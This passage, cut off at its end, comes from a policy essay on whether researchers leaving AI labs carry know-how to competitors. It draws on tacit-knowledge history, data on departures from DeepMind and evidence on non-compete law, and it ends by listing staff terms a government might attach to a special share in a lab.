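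One problem was that the experts did not know which details mattered. In Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins gives the example of a heavy capacitor. Someone who had seen a working laser would build a frame to hold the capacitor close to the top electrode, but someone with only the circuit diagram would put it on the bench, and the longer lead would stop the laser from working. The experts could also make the job look harder than it was. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the electrodes had to be very precise. A British laboratory could not make them, while an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, which worked well.

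Collins acknowledged that he chose a case that suited his argument, because the field was new and few physicists had learned the craft as students. His footnotes also contain some evidence against his argument, since a British defence laboratory and a French one were no more than six months behind the Canadians in building a more advanced version of the laser. By contrast, *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes a Russian measurement of sapphire crystals that Western scientists needed about twenty years to repeat, partly because they lacked the Russians' tacit knowledge.

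The laser builders often let competitors' engineers look around and ask questions. AI labs do not, so a lab that wants that kind of help generally has to hire someone.

### Building the bomb again

For *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed American weapons designers and studied how the bomb had spread. They argued that if the designers retired without training successors, nuclear weapons would in an important sense be uninvented, and a later generation would have to reinvent them.

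Their history of Los Alamos, reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), shows how badly physicists underestimated the work. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer thought three experienced theorists and about as many younger ones could probably solve the theoretical problems of the design. The first plan for the laboratory had room for about forty people. Less than three years later it had some 3,000 technical staff, who had needed to work out how to cast plutonium, mould explosives without cracks and fire dozens of detonators at the same instant.

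Decades later, designers still could not calculate everything from theory. They told MacKenzie and Spinardi that their computer programs explained 95% of the physics at best and sometimes only half, and that a prediction within 25% of the measured size of the explosion was "pretty good". Experienced designers relied on their judgment for the rest. According to *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis's article in the CIA's journal, it took about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into an experienced designer, and the United States had only about fifty at the height of the Cold War.

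Dennis's best example is the Livermore laboratory, which the United States set up in 1952 to compete with Los Alamos. Its staff had all of Los Alamos's documents, but their first two tests failed, and one left the test tower standing. The example is weaker than it looks because Livermore had deliberately tried new materials and designs, and new designs often fail even when experienced people build them.

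A comparison between Britain and the Soviet Union suggests that access to experienced people was not the main constraint on building an atomic bomb. Both countries learned from Klaus Fuchs, but the Soviet Union had only the documents he passed to it, while Britain had Fuchs himself and other scientists who had worked at Los Alamos. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. Britain, which started later and spent far less, tested its first in 1952. Dennis concludes that a country without tacit knowledge fails more often at first, spends more and takes longer, but still succeeds if it has the resources and the will.

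Rare skills can also become common. When biologists first used the polymerase chain reaction, a way of copying DNA, a laboratory typically depended on one technician with "golden hands". Later, Dennis notes, companies built the skill into machines that any laboratory could buy. Similarly, free software now handles much of the work of splitting an AI training run across thousands of chips, which the teams behind the first large language models had to work out themselves.

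### Engineers and analysts who changed employers

Patents let economists follow knowledge between companies, because each patent cites the earlier inventions it builds on. In *Localization of Knowledge and the Mobility of Engineers in Regional Networks* (1999), Paul Almeida and Bruce Kogut traced citations to important semiconductor inventions. They found that knowledge tended to stay local only in certain regions, most clearly in Silicon Valley, and that engineers who changed companies helped spread it there. The finding supports Gilson's account of the valley, though it does not show how much of the spread would have happened without those moves.

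*Recruiting for Ideas* (Jasjit Singh and Ajay Agrawal, 2011) measured how much more a company uses an inventor's earlier patents after hiring that inventor. Use roughly tripled, but the new hires themselves accounted for almost half of the increase because they kept building on their own old ideas, and their share fell only slowly over the years. A company that hires a researcher therefore gets the use of that person's ideas at once, while colleagues take much longer to absorb them. If the researcher soon leaves again, as Noam Shazeer left Google, some of what the company paid for probably leaves too.

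Patent studies provide little direct evidence about AI labs, because the labs keep their most valuable training methods secret. When a researcher takes such a method to a competitor, no patent citation records the transfer.

*Can They Take It With Them?* (Boris Groysberg, Linda-Eling Lee and Ashish Nanda, 2008) followed about a thousand star analysts at American investment banks. On average, those who changed banks did worse immediately, and their performance stayed lower for at least five years. The decline was largest for analysts who moved alone or to a weaker bank, and was not significant for those who moved with colleagues or to a stronger one. An analyst's work differs from an AI researcher's, but both depend heavily on colleagues and on their employer's tools.

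### Counting departures from DeepMind

Until recently, Google DeepMind boasted that nobody left, according to Fortune (2026). In June 2026, John Jumper announced his move to Anthropic two days after Shazeer announced his to OpenAI, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026). Jeff Dean left in August with Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le, two of Google's best-known AI researchers, and Sanjay Ghemawat, who had built much of the company's computing infrastructure with Dean.

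The most detailed figures come from Zeki, the data company whose count of AlphaFold2 authors Nolan reported. Zeki followed 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. DeepMind hired about twelve for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, and about two by the third quarter of 2026. In 2025 the ratio of hires to departures was 3 to 1 at Meta, 5.7 to 1 at OpenAI and 22 to 1 at Anthropic. Of the people who left DeepMind in the latest twelve months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

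These ratios are a weaker measure of loyalty than they seem, because they also depend on how fast a company is growing. Zeki estimates that research and engineering staff have grown by about 27% a year at DeepMind and 152% at Anthropic. If each lab lost 10% of its staff every year, DeepMind would have to hire the equivalent of 37% of its staff each year to grow that fast, or 3.7 people for each one who left. Anthropic would have to hire 162%, or about 16 people for each one who left. Growth alone could therefore account for most of the gap between the two labs.

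Zeki also reports that DeepMind had a net loss in language models, because specialists in language and multimodal models made up 19.2% of leavers but only 15.6% of joiners. These shares don't establish a net loss without the total numbers of leavers and joiners. If DeepMind hired two people for each one who left, it gained about 31 such specialists for every 19 it lost. The specialists who left may still have been more experienced, but the figures don't measure that.

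Zeki relies on public information, which people update late or not at all, and it says it may undercount staff. It also leaves out managers and executives, who often know the most about a lab's plans. Most importantly, it can't measure what people knew from public profiles that only show where they went.

By Zeki's count, 45% of AlphaFold2's authors had left DeepMind, but the *Financial Times* found that almost a quarter of the AlphaFold researchers had left, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic*. The newspaper may have counted authors from several papers, and Zeki may have counted moves to Isomorphic Labs, a drug discovery company with the same owner, as departures. If a quarter of the same people left over the same five years, they left at about 5% a year, half the rate that Zeki's count implies.

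#### Did the departures set DeepMind back?

By August 2026, Google's strongest released model ranked behind those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and one or two Chinese labs on a widely used index, Nolan reported. Much of the problem predated the departures. DeepMind engineers traced it to the summer of 2025, when Google prioritized search and chat while competitors worked on coding. Gemini 3.5 Pro had already missed its promised June release by the time many of the best-known people left. Google's position was also one of the reasons staff left, so the setback may have been as much a cause of the departures as a result of them.

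Meta's position on the index is also hard to interpret. It had hired many researchers from DeepMind and OpenAI and was spending tens of billions of dollars a year on data centres. Its models were now ahead of Google's, but nobody outside the company can say how much of the improvement came from the hires.

### What leavers have built

Companies founded by leavers provide a better test, because they start with little except people and money.

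#### Anthropic

Anthropic's founders included Tom Brown, who was first author on the 2020 paper about OpenAI's large language model GPT-3, and Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who had worked out how a model's performance improves with size. The company raised $124 million in May 2021. That December it published research on models of up to 52 billion parameters, compared with 175 billion for GPT-3.

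What Anthropic's founders knew did not let them build a very large model before anyone else. AI21 Labs, an Israeli start-up whose founders included none of GPT-3's authors, released a model slightly larger than GPT-3 in August 2021, fifteen months after OpenAI's paper. Evidently a company could copy GPT-3 without anyone who had built it. But AI21 did not go on to compete with the leading labs, while Anthropic did. Anthropic's founders may have had better judgement about what to try next, which no paper contained. They may also have been better at attracting money and staff.

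In the autumn of 2023 Amazon and Google together promised to invest up to $6 billion in Anthropic. In March 2024 its Claude 3 Opus became the first model to overtake GPT-4 on a popular ranking by users. Anthropic's founders had taken about three years to catch up with OpenAI, the lab they had left. They had far less computing power than OpenAI for most of that time.

#### Mistral

Arthur Mensch left DeepMind, and Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix left Meta, to found Mistral in Paris in the spring of 2023. Within weeks they raised €105 million. That September, the company released Mistral 7B, a small model that beat a Meta model nearly twice its size on every test Mistral published.

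Lample and Lacroix had worked on LLaMA, Meta's family of language models, so they were repeating work they had just done. They also did not need much computing power. Meta reported that training its 7-billion-parameter model had taken about 184,000 chip-hours, or roughly $370,000 at $2 an hour. That leaves out failed experiments and salaries, but it shows that a small team with a modest budget could train a good small model quickly.

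Meta had also published a detailed account of LLaMA in February 2023, including its data sources and training settings. Several competent teams without the founders followed it, though few got such good results so soon. The founders' skill probably explains part of the difference.

#### Later start-ups

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines in February 2025 with a large group from OpenAI and other labs. It raised $2 billion that July. Although it had plenty of skill and money, the company chose not to start with a frontier model of its own. Its first product, released in October, was a service for adapting open models that other companies had trained. In January 2026 three of its senior people, including co-founder Barret Zoph, returned to OpenAI, so some of the knowledge that had left OpenAI was back there within a year of the company's founding.

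David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, founded Ineffable Intelligence in London in 2026 with $1.1 billion of seed funding, Nolan reports. That is nearly nine times what Anthropic raised in its first round. Ioannis Antonoglou, who worked on AlphaGo with him, left DeepMind in 2024 to found Reflection AI with Misha Laskin. Reflection AI raised $2 billion in October 2025 to build open models. It is too early to judge how much these companies have gained from what their founders learned at DeepMind.

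| Company | Leavers came mainly from | Early funding | First notable release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | OpenAI | $124 million, May 2021 | Claude, March 2023 |
| Mistral | Meta and DeepMind | €105 million, June 2023 | Mistral 7B, September 2023 |
| Thinking Machines | OpenAI | $2 billion, July 2025 | Adaptation service, October 2025 |

These companies became well known, so they make leavers look more successful than they usually are. Many start-ups with founders from leading labs never train a competitive model, and nobody seems to have compiled a full list.

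### Explanations that do not involve leavers

#### Published research

Scientists have not been very worried about the breakup of DeepMind's AlphaFold team because, according to Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*, researchers elsewhere had already reproduced and extended much of its work. AlphaFold 3 is a good test, because DeepMind published a detailed paper in May 2024 but withheld the code. By November, without needing DeepMind's authors, the start-up Chai Discovery and a team at MIT had each released a model that they said was about as accurate.

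The laser builders could not do this from published papers, but software is easier to copy than apparatus. A method written as code or precise pseudocode has no equivalent of the capacitor lead. The two teams were also already experts in the field, as Collins would have expected. But most leading labs publish no detailed account of their best language models, which gives competitors much less to work from.

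#### Independent discovery

In September 2024 OpenAI released an early version of o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, but did not disclose its training method. DeepSeek showed a similar model ten weeks later and published its own method in January 2025. Mark Chen, a research chief at OpenAI, said that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1.

No one has reported that a former OpenAI employee helped DeepSeek. OpenAI suspected that DeepSeek had trained on the output of OpenAI's models, which would be another way to make progress without hiring anyone. Other labs also learned from the release of o1 that the approach worked, just as other countries learned from Hiroshima that an atomic bomb was possible.

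In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution examined the careers of the researchers who wrote DeepSeek's papers. More than half had never left China to study or work, and nearly a quarter had spent some time at American institutions, mostly universities. DeepSeek's success therefore owed little to people leaving American frontier labs.

Little research directly measures how fast secret methods spread. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in early 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. That gap is in model capability, so it reflects published papers, independent work, copied output and chips as well as hired staff. Still, such a short lag suggests that most secrets do not stay exclusive for long, whatever the route.

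#### Money

No published study of AI labs seems to separate the effect of the knowledge that departing researchers took with them from the effect of the funding they received. One reason is that the two arrive together. Investors gave Silver $1.1 billion because of who he was, so his funding and his knowledge are not independent causes.

The cleanest evidence separating a team's loss from a competitor's gain comes from outside AI. *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation* (Jaravel, Petkova and Bell, 2018) studied American inventors whose collaborators died young. A death removes a person without sending their skill to a competitor or changing the employer's budget. Eight years later, the surviving collaborators' patents, weighted by citations, were down by 15%. This shows that working relationships have value that a replacement does not restore, but the study did not measure how much a competitor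 would have gained by hiring the person who died.

### Compute

A researcher who leaves a lab does not take its computing power. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated that, between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power a model needs to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. This rate can be used to set a rough upper limit on how much capability leaves with researchers.

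Suppose that a competitor's methods are *m* months behind the leader's, and that a group of leavers brings all of the leader's current methods. Each chip the competitor owns then does the work of

2^(*m*/8)

chips before. The table gives the competitor's effective computing power as a share of the leader's, before and after the leavers arrive.

| Months behind | Gain from the new methods | Competitor with as many chips as the leader | Competitor with a tenth of the chips |
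|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.7 times | 59% → 100% | 6% → 10% |
| 12 | 2.8 times | 35% → 100% | 4% → 10% |
| 24 | 8 times | 13% → 100% | 1% → 10% |

The researchers who leave multiply both competitors' computing power by the same factor. The competitor with as many chips as the lab they left catches up completely, while the one with a tenth as many remains far behind. A competitor that is only a year behind gains less from these researchers than it would from tripling its chips.

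The real gain would usually be smaller. Leavers rarely know all of a lab's methods, and the competitor may have found some of them already. A method may also help less on a small cluster. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce the efficiency gains in small experiments but could account for only a small part of them. They concluded that much of the rest came from methods that help more as training runs get larger. Someone who learned those methods at a lab with a hundred thousand chips would benefit less from them at a lab with a thousand.

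DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but American restrictions on exports of advanced chips.

Compute is less of a limit on new ideas. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Peter Barnett (2025) estimated that researchers could have developed half of 36 training methods used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 on a machine with just eight Nvidia H100 chips. A skilled researcher who leaves a lab can therefore keep developing useful methods on a small budget, even if only a richer lab can use them at full scale.

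### One leaver or a group

One person can make a large difference. When the physicists at Los Alamos got stuck on implosion, which compresses plutonium with explosives, the British physicist Geoffrey Taylor supplied most of the intuition they lacked, according to MacKenzie. Unlike them, he was an expert in how fluids move. But he joined a laboratory that already had money, equipment and hundreds of able colleagues. His knowledge would have achieved little at a laboratory without these.

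A researcher who leaves an AI lab is most useful to another lab that is already close behind, because that lab can test remembered ideas immediately. A lab with few chips and little experience would get less from the same person and might not know what to ask.

People who move as a group bring more than they would separately. Taber (2013), reviewing Collins's later book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, explains that Collins came to see an important kind of tacit knowledge as belonging to a community rather than to any one member. The analysts who kept up their performance after moving with colleagues may have benefited from this knowledge. It could also help explain why Mistral's three founders needed only five months.

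To judge which departures matter most, a government would need to look at where people go as well as who they are. A Nobel laureate who founds a start-up with a few hundred chips will probably move less capability in the first year than five little-known engineers who leave together for a competitor with a large cluster. But the start-up can raise money and buy more chips, and if it does, its founders will have lost only part of their skill by then.

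## Whether restrictions on leaving work, and what they cost

If know-how moves with people, a rule that makes it harder to change jobs should slow the spread of know-how. It may also lower researchers' pay, keep new companies from forming and reduce the number of new ideas. Economists have measured these effects in US states that changed their law on non-competes or inevitable disclosure. They compare how outcomes changed for people in those states with how they changed for people in states whose law stayed the same. Anything that affected both groups equally, such as a recession, cancels out.

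The method works best when a state changes its law for reasons unrelated to its labour market. Michigan did so by accident.

### Michigan's accidental repeal

A Michigan statute of 1905, much like California's section 16600, made non-competes void. In March 1985 the legislature repealed the ban as part of a reform of the state's antitrust laws. Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2008), in *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Noncompete Experiment*, found more than twenty pages of legislative analysis that never mentioned non-competes. One Michigan lawyer said of the repeal, "We backed our way into it," and another told them he knew of nobody who had lobbied for the change.

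The sample was 98,468 inventors who had patented before the repeal, either in Michigan or in one of ten other states that did not enforce non-competes. A patent names the inventor and usually the employer, so the researchers counted a job change whenever an inventor's next patent named a different employer. In the 2008 draft, the repeal cut the rate at which Michigan inventors outside the car industry changed employers by 19.8%, relative to the other states. *Non-compete Agreements*, a later review by Marx and Fleming, gives the figure in the 2009 published article as 8.1%, so the size of the effect is uncertain. It also depends on the comparison with the other states, because job changes levelled off in Michigan after 1985 while they kept rising elsewhere.

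In the draft, the repeal held back inventors more if they built mostly on their own company's patents or worked in a narrow field. An AI researcher who has spent years on one lab's private training methods resembles both groups.

The estimates also include people who never signed a non-compete. In a later survey of engineers, nearly half said an employer had asked them to sign one. If the same was true in Michigan and the law affected only those who signed, an average fall of 8.1% would mean a fall of at least 16% among signers. Even then, most moves would still have happened.

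Marx, Singh and Fleming (2015), in *Regional disadvantage?*, found that inventors moved from Michigan to states that did not enforce non-competes, and that the effect was strongest among those who collaborated most and whose work had the most impact. According to Marx and Fleming's review, the result held after excluding moves to California, and disappeared when the researchers treated Ohio or Pennsylvania, rather than Michigan, as the state that had changed its law.

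Others left their field. *Regional Technological Dynamism and Noncompete Clauses* (2016) found that after the repeal, Michigan's technical professionals switched industries more often than similar workers elsewhere, and that those who switched earned less. Marx also interviewed 52 patent holders in speech recognition. A quarter of those who had signed a non-compete and then changed jobs went into another industry. No former employer had sued any of them, but they expected trouble if they stayed in the industry.

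### Hawaii and inevitable disclosure

Hawaii, by contrast, banned non-competes for employees of technology businesses in 2015. Balasubramanian, Chang and colleagues found in *Locked In?* that the ban raised mobility by 11% and the wages of new hires by 4%. Hawaii's technology industry is small, though, and the law also banned promises not to recruit former colleagues, as the Economic Innovation Group's *The Effects of Noncompete Agreement Reforms* (2023) points out. Some of the extra movement may have been workers following former colleagues to new employers.

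The same study found that technology workers who started a job in a state with average enforcement had, eight years later, held about 8% fewer jobs and earned 4.6% less in total than similar workers who started in a state with no enforcement. An earlier version by Balasubramanian and colleagues, which covered thirty states, also found that workers under stricter enforcement were more likely to leave the state.

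The inevitable disclosure doctrine restrains people even if they have signed nothing. Png and Samila, in *Trade Secrets Law and Engineer/Scientist Mobility*, found 15% higher mobility among engineers and scientists where state courts had ruled against the doctrine. Contigiani, Hsu and Barankay (2018), in *Trade secrets and innovation*, followed 353,889 inventors between 1976 and 2003. After courts in Illinois, New York, Washington, Utah and Iowa accepted the doctrine, inventors' output there fell by 4% to 6%, measured by patents weighted by how often later patents cited them. In Illinois, where the PepsiCo case took place, output fell by about 7% compared with other Midwestern states. Rulings against the doctrine had no measurable effect on inventors' output, presumably because they left the law as it was.

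Other studies of the doctrine disagree about its effect on innovation. Chakraverty, Gong and Singh (2019), in *The Effect of Labor Mobility on Corporate Innovation*, also found lower output at companies in states that accepted it. *Intellectual property allocation and firm investments in innovation*, a University of Texas dissertation, found more innovation and more investment in high-technology industries. The results may differ because researchers have to decide from court rulings which states accepted the doctrine and when. New York's position was unclear enough that Contigiani and colleagues treated it as reversed in 2003.

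According to ScienceBlog, a 2025 study in *Labour Economics* found that companies in states with the doctrine raised capital investment by 3.5% but did not meaningfully increase research spending, and their workers' careers progressed more slowly. That result gives a government little reason to expect that restrictions would lead labs to do more research.

### Investment and training against new ideas

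The economic case for restrictions is that a company will spend more on research and training if its staff cannot take the results to a competitor. Marx and Fleming describe some evidence for this, a study by Mark Garmaise of executives in Florida, Louisiana and Texas, which all changed their non-compete laws. Where enforcement was stricter, companies invested more in their executives' skills but spent less on research. The executives invested less in their own skills, changed jobs less often and earned less.

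*Innovation, Inventor Mobility, and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements* (Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei, 2023), the most thorough recent study, finds that stricter enforcement of noncompetes leads to fewer inventions despite more investment. It scores every state's law each year from 1991 to 2014, identifies 73 changes, and compares fifteen states after their first change with eleven states that never changed. Judges made nine-tenths of the changes in individual lawsuits. This makes the comparison more reliable, because a judge deciding one worker's case is unlikely to be responding to trends in innovation.

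In the December 2024 version of their paper, which they revised again in January 2026, Johnson and colleagues found that a typical tightening of the law cut citation-weighted patents by 16% to 18%. Companies invested more in intangible assets such as research but patented less. Inventors changed employers less often, and people started fewer new firms. Inventors moving to other states did not account for all of the loss. The model implies that citation-weighted patents would have fallen by 23% if every state had tightened its law by the same amount.

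Reinmuth and Rockall (2024), in *Innovation through Labor Mobility*, found a 13% fall in patents after a typical tightening, mostly at established companies. This need not mean fewer inventions, because companies that can hold on to their staff may keep more of their inventions secret instead of patenting them. Johnson and colleagues checked for this and found that patents also fell in the drug and medical device industries, where companies patent almost everything because competitors can take a product apart. Reinmuth and Rockall (2025), in *Protect or Prevent?*, likewise concluded that companies were not just switching away from patents.

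Johnson and colleagues leave California out of their main comparison because its patenting grew so fast in the 1990s that no other state was a good match. They report that the estimated harm is no smaller when they include California and two other states they had left out. But the result still comes mainly from states with no frontier labs.

The studies also disagree about why restrictions reduce innovation. Johnson and colleagues found that stricter enforcement affected patents that drew on other companies' inventions twice as much as other patents, which suggests that knowledge was spreading more slowly. Contigiani and colleagues found no support for that explanation. Their results fit better with the idea that inventors have less reason to prove how good they are when competitors can't easily hire them.

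Johnson and colleagues count the slower spread of knowledge as a drawback, but a government that wants to keep know-how in place is trying to achieve it. If they are right, a restriction would serve that aim but reduce innovation. If Contigiani and colleagues are right, a restriction could make researchers work less hard without doing much to stop ideas from spreading. A lab could offset the lost effort with its own rewards for good work, and the frontier labs already pay enough to do so.

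Employers sometimes warn that without non-competes they would have to sue more people over trade secrets. *Can You Keep a Secret?* tested this with court filings from states that banned non-competes. Trade secret claims fell in the long run, even as people changed jobs more often. Claims rose in states whose courts endorsed inevitable disclosure. This supports the view that the law can punish theft without restricting job changes, though lawsuit counts exclude leaks that nobody noticed.

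### What the British evidence covers

In its response to the government's plans, the CMA cited its own research showing that about 26% of British workers believe they have a non-compete and another 23% are not sure. More than 40% believe they have one in information technology and in professional and scientific services. The government has estimated that non-competes keep up to 400,000 people from joining or starting a competitor, about 8% of the five million who have one.

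The CMA's best evidence that a ban helps comes from Austria, which banned non-competes for lower-paid workers in 2006. Those workers then changed jobs more often, with the largest increases in moves to better companies and to higher-paid jobs. For highly paid technical staff, the CMA relied mainly on the history of Silicon Valley, including Gilson's comparison with Route 128. The British case for reform is therefore stronger for lower-paid workers than for AI researchers.

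In a 2022 survey that the CMA also used, nine in ten employees who had known about the clause before signing did not try to negotiate, and about half said their employer had presented it as non-negotiable. A senior AI researcher with several job offers is in a stronger position to negotiate, so if they accept a year's wait, their pay may already compensate them for it.

### Average effects and rare harms

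These studies measure wages, job changes and patents across thousands of people. A government with a special share in a lab worries instead that one person will take a dangerous capability to a hostile state or to a company that will handle it carelessly. A rule can do harm on average and still be sensible if it prevents one such move.

Whether it is sensible depends on how many people must wait for each move it affects. Suppose that holding one leaver for a year costs *c* in pay and lost work, that the chance of a leaver going to a dangerous recipient is *q*, and that the harm from such a move would be *H*. If the wait prevents a share *e* of that harm, it is worth imposing when

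*q* × *e* × *H* > *c*

Here *c* is $1 million and *e* is 75%, the share of know-how that goes out of date in twelve months if its half-life is six months. The values of *q* below are invented because nobody has published real ones.

| Who has to wait | Chance of a dangerous move, *q* | Harm at which the wait pays |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who leaves the lab | 1 in 500 | $667 million |
| A few dozen people who know the whole recipe | 1 in 20 | $27 million |
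| Only people joining a named list of labs | Certain | $1.3 million |

The second row assumes that a hostile lab would try hardest to recruit the people who know the most. The option in the third row looks far cheaper because it doesn't restrict anyone else, but a researcher could avoid the wait by joining an unlisted company that works for a listed one.

The wait must also be enforceable. For a researcher already beyond the reach of the courts, *e* is close to zero, so the wait is rarely worth imposing.

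A restriction can also increase the number of dangerous moves, if it makes people want to leave while they still can. If the number of moves is multiplied by *k* and the wait prevents a fraction *e* of the harm from each, total harm is *k* × (1 − *e*) times what it was before. The restriction therefore backfires when *k* is greater than 1 / (1 − *e*). If the wait prevents 75% of the harm, dangerous moves would have to more than quadruple for the restriction to backfire, but if it prevents only 25%, an increase of more than a third would be enough.

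Michigan's case shows that restrictions push some people to leave the state, and that the most valued people are the most likely to go. But moving from Detroit to Seattle is much easier than moving to another country, and few researchers who resent a waiting period would respond by joining a lab in a hostile country. They would more likely go to an allied country or a start-up. That could still worry a government concerned about careless handling, since a new company with a few dozen staff may have weak security.

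Average effects matter even to a government that cares only about rare ones, because the country's lead may shrink by more than a strict rule protects if the rule makes its labs less inventive or persuades good researchers to start their careers elsewhere. A rule covering thirty people would barely change a state's patent count, but it could have a noticeable effect within the lab if those thirty do much of the important work.

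### Google DeepMind's waits and its losses

DeepMind has imposed long waits and still lost many of its best-known researchers. Nobody knows how many people would have left without the waits, so these departures don't show that the waits failed.

If the waits reduced departures by 8.1%, the amount by which the Michigan repeal reduced job changes, a lab that loses 10% of its staff a year would have lost 10.9% without the waits. Outsiders could not detect this difference, since even the published counts of departed AlphaFold researchers differ by much more. DeepMind also has staff in California, where it cannot enforce a non-compete, so a company-wide count includes people who don't have to wait.

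A rule meant mainly to delay people also can't be judged by how many leave. A better test is whether competitors gained less from people who left DeepMind than from people who left labs that impose no wait, but there is no public evidence on that.

The waits may also have made it harder for DeepMind to hire, because a researcher choosing between DeepMind and a San Francisco lab may count the wait against DeepMind. Counts of departures do not include people who turned down an offer for that reason.

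### What data would settle the dispute

The effect of these restrictions on ordinary job changes is the easiest to measure. Economists would need personnel records from several labs showing each departing employee's contract terms, resignation date, next employer and start date, and whether the old employer waived the waiting period. Public profiles include only some of this information, and often late.

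If Parliament passes the planned British cap on non-competes, economists could compare DeepMind's London and Californian staff before and after it takes effect. Both groups have the same employer and stock and much the same view of Google's prospects, but the cap would apply only to the London staff. The records would have to start before October 2026, when the prime minister promised to legislate, because some people may now be postponing their resignations until the law changes. DeepMind would also have to disclose any changes to its notice periods, because longer garden leave could hide the cap's effect.

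A lab could itself measure how fast its know-how goes out of date. It could train small models with the methods it used six, twelve and twenty-four months ago, and compare each with a model trained using methods public at the time of the test. The computing power that the old methods still saved would show how useful a leaver's knowledge of them would be after a wait of the same length. The test would not measure the leaver's general skill.

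Statistics are unlikely to show whether restrictions reduce dangerous moves, because such moves are too rare. Suppose one researcher a year goes from a group of labs to a hostile recipient, and a restriction would halve that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a statistician would have to observe a restricted group and an equally large unrestricted one for more than forty years.

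Evidence on those moves would have to come from individual cases, as it does for Klaus Fuchs and the atomic bomb. For each known move, investigators would need to find out what the person knew, what the new lab could do before and after they arrived, and whether a waiting period or travel rule delayed them or made them leave sooner. No government appears to have published such a study of AI researchers.

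## What staff terms a government could attach to its share

A government that negotiates a special share in a lab can ask for promises about staff as well as the usual vetoes. Governments already get such promises from companies, mostly when reviewing foreign investments. The published examples cover whom a company may employ and what its employees may see, but not people who resign.

### Staff conditions that governments already impose

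CFIUS, the American committee that reviews foreign takeovers, can approve a risky deal on conditions. It did this or took similar steps for 25 of the notices that companies filed in 2025, about 12% of the total. Its *Annual Report to Congress* for that year lists conditions that include letting only authorised people see certain technology, keeping some categories of staff out of certain positions, and appointing a security officer acceptable to the government. The report for 2024 also lists "restricting the hiring of certain personnel". The reports give only examples and the agreements are confidential, so an agreement may contain a term on departures that the reports don't mention.

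CFIUS can fine a company that breaks its agreement. In August 2024 it announced a $60 million penalty against T-Mobile, its largest until then, according to Fenwick's *CFIUS Annual Report Shows Oversight and Monitoring Remain Active Despite Decrease*. In 2020 and 2021 T-Mobile had failed to prevent unauthorised access to certain sensitive data and had been slow to report some incidents.

Besides the charter's limit on pay cuts, the U.S. Steel deal includes a security agreement that requires the company to put US citizens on its board and in key management jobs. *Tools of Statecraft* (2026), the *Harvard Law Review* comment on the share, notes that earlier CFIUS agreements also reserved certain jobs for citizens. David Plotinsky, a former head of the Justice Department's foreign investment reviews, told S&P Global that the golden share's purpose was "not that different from what CFIUS often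 does".

The government could impose similar conditions on an AI lab with a foreign investor, even without a special share. CFIUS can review a minority investment in a company with critical technology if the investor gains a board seat or access to non-public technical information. Investors from the United Arab Emirates, some of whom have put money into OpenAI, filed 18 notices in 2025. But CFIUS cannot review a purely passive stake, and it has become less likely to clear deals with conditions. It did so for 41 of 286 deals in 2022 and 16 of 209 in 2024, according to Dechert's *CFIUS Annual Report 2026* (2026).

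#### The Dutch order on Nexperia

The Netherlands went further in September 2025, when its economy minister used a 1952 emergency law for the first time, against Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in Nijmegen. For a year the company could not change its assets, intellectual property, activities or personnel, according to Taylor Wessing (2025). Baker McKenzie's *Dutch Government Uses Rare Emergency Powers to Intervene in Chinese-Owned Nexperia* (2025) adds that the company needed approval to dismiss executives.

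The Dutch government accused Nexperia's chief executive, whom a court had by then suspended, of improperly transferring technology and knowledge to a foreign entity. The Government of the Netherlands' *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) explains that the government suspended its order under the Act in November 2025 while talks with China continued. Even a freeze on personnel covers only what the company does, such as dismissing people or moving them abroad, so a Nexperia engineer could have resigned without putting the company in breach.

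#### The British order on a university licence

The UK's National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers block an acquisition or attach conditions to it. The Act covers assets as well as companies, including "ideas, information or techniques" that have economic value. Browne Jacobson (2022) gives designs, databases and algorithms as examples.

In July 2022 a minister used the Act to block a deal for the first time. The University of Manchester had licensed vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company, Beijing Infinite Vision Technology. The minister blocked the deal because the technology could help to build military capabilities, according to the UK government's *Publication of notice of final order* (2022). The Act covered the licence even though no company had changed hands. The parties had reported the deal voluntarily, because the duty to notify does not cover asset purchases,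 as Stevens & Bolton's *First blocking of asset deal under NSI Act* (2022) points out.

Six months later the minister changed the order to clarify the university's "obligations regarding its employees", according to the UK government's *Publication of notice of final order variation* (2023). The notice does not describe those obligations. Presumably the university needed to know how far an order about technology also applied to employees who knew that technology.

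Ordinary hiring probably falls outside the Act, because the buyer must gain a right or interest that lets it use or control the asset, and an employer gains no such right over a recruit's memory. But when a licence brings a deal within the Act, the minister's order, unlike a special share, can bind individuals as well as companies, and breaking it is a crime.

### Five possible terms

Suppose that a government is negotiating a special share in a lab with 300 researchers. It might ask for these terms.

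- **Departure notices:** the lab tells the government within two working days when anyone on an agreed list of senior staff resigns, or when fifteen researchers have resigned within three months.
- **Garden leave:** where the law allows, the lab gives researchers six months' notice periods with a garden-leave clause, and releases nobody early without consent.
- **Access limits:** only people on a list can see the lab's most valuable secrets, and a security officer acceptable to the government checks the list.
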